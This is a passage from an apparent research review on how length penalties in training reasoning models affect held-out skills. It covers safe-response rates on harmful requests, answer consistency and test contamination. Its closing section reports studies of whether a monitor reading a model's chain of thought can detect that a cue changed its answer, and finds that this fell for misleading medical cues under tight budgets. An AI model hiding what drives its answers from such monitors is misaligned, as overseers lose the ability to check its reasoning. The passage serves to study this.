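Refusing harmful requests is even further from mathematics. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, tested released models on 400 harmful requests (HarmBench), questions that the accompanying text does not answer (FaithEval), and knowledge questions in 29 languages (MMLU-ProX). Higher is better in every column:

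| Model | Safe responses | Unanswerable questions | 29 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8% | 75.8% | 65.9% |
| With L1-Exact | 58.8% | 79.0% | 68.2% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 21.5% | 51.0% | 26.2% |
| With L1-Exact | 20.3% | 34.6% | 25.7% |

The same method damaged different skills in different models. Qwen3-8B's rate of safe responses to harmful requests fell by ten percentage points, well outside the sampling noise, but its results on the other two tests improved. DeepScaleR became much worse at recognising unanswerable questions. An evaluation with only one held-out test would have missed at least one of these losses.

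O1-Pruner also lowered a 32B model's safety score by ten points. Zeng and colleagues use a merged score that also reflects response length, where 1 means no change. On the safety test, this model's merged score was 1.02 because its responses were half as long.

None of these comparisons has a control run, so the losses may come from training on mathematics or from the way L1 teaches models to follow a length target. The informal experiment with Arora and Zanette's penalty did include a control run for this test. In that experiment, all three models gave short, blunt refusals more often when asked for help with fraud, but the share of requests they complied with changed only slightly. So length penalties may not harm safety in general, though the two studies used different requests and penalties.

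Some losses can be detected without new correct answers, because the model's answers become inconsistent with one another. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports results on seven decision tasks for three models trained on competition mathematics with different length controls. One task was to predict from medical records whether a patient had diabetes. The original Olmo3-7B answered yes when the patient's glucose was in the diabetic range and almost always answered no otherwise. After training with L1 and a budget of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of responses for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose.

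The share of the model's repeated answers that matched its most common answer fell from 99.4% to 83.5%. L1 made Qwen3-4B more consistent on another task, predicting the outcome of bank marketing. Many papers already sample several responses per question to reduce noise, so they could report this kind of change without generating more responses.

### Remembered answers

A model may have seen a test's questions and answers in its original training data. This is called contamination, and researchers usually worry that it inflates scores. It could also hide a loss of accuracy caused by a length penalty, because a model that remembers an answer can give it without reasoning.

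Suppose the model remembers 60% of the answers on a test and always gets those questions right. On the rest, a length penalty reduces its accuracy from 50% to 40%. Its total score goes from 80% to 76%. In general, if m is the share of questions it remembers,

measured loss = (1 − m) × loss on the other questions.

Tu and colleagues looked for contamination by giving models only the first 80% of a question's text and checking whether their continuations reached the right answer to the full question.

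| Model | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.0% | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.0% | 52.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 58.2% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the last fifth of the question text made surprisingly little difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, which is about 64% in a standardised test with the complete questions. The model must often have been able to fill in the missing text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a widely used starting model, is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

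The near-zero scores on AIME 2025 are weaker evidence that this test is uncontaminated, because its questions are also much harder. Llama's low scores may partly reflect weaker mathematical ability. The Qwen models had no consistent advantage over Llama on a set of factual questions outside mathematics, which supports the explanation that they remember mathematics tests in particular.

Tu and colleagues did not test length penalties, so the idea that contamination hides accuracy losses from brevity is an inference. The results in *Correct, Concise and Complete* are consistent with it. For all nine trained versions of Qwen3-8B, the change in accuracy from the starting model was worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. With the harshest truncation schedule, for example, accuracy fell by 4.3 points on AIME 2024 and 13.0 on AIME 2025. The 2024 questions had been public for over a year when Qwen3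 came out, and the 2025 questions for less than three months.

But the starting model also used 23% more tokens on AIME 2025, so the penalties had more reasoning to cut. In contrast, the fixed penalty per step lowered accuracy by 7.3 points on AIME 2024 and only 3.8 on AIME 2025, although DeepSeek released the starting model before AIME 2025 took place. The MiMo checkpoint also lost less accuracy on AIME 2025 than on AIME as a whole. Contamination may hide losses in some papers, but the two AIME years don't show a consistent effect.

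A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could split MATH-500 by whether the starting model can recover the answer from a partial question, then compare the penalised run with a control run on each part. They would have to match the two parts for difficulty, because easy questions are probably also easier to complete.

Changing the questions is another way to make remembered answers useless. Chen and colleagues rewrote MATH problems to include an invented rule, such as a different order of arithmetic operations. Their 7B model's accuracy was 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones. In their printed example, the model ignored the new rule and used the usual one.

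They describe this as recitation in place of reasoning. Some of the drop could be because unfamiliar rules make problems harder, and they did not test the model as it was before reinforcement learning. A useful test of a length penalty would compare a penalised run with a control run on the same rewritten problems. A model that has learned to answer quickly might be more likely to fall back on the familiar rule, but nobody seems to have measured this.

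### What accuracy does not record

Accuracy and token counts don't show whether a model's written reasoning has become a poorer guide to what drove its answer. Studies disagree about whether length penalties have this effect, partly because they measure different things. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness by how much the reasoning helps another model predict the answers to related questions. Faithfulness fell in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently. They also measured monitorability, which is whether a monitor reading the reasoning can tell that a cue, such as a colleague's opinion, changed the answer. Monitorability was mostly preserved, but it fell sharply for misleading cues in medical questions under the tightest length budget. The informal experiment with Qwen3-4B considered only responses in which a hint had changed the answer,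 and found that the share whose reasoning openly relied on the hint rose as responses got shorter. Arora and Zanette had reported a fall, but they searched for words such as "professor", which also counts reasoning that mentions the hint and then claims to ignore it. When the two researchers who ran the Qwen3-4B experiment rescored Arora and Zanette's models by reliance on the hint, the share rose there too. These findings are compatible, since a model's reasoning can rely openly on hints more often while its answers become harder to predict.
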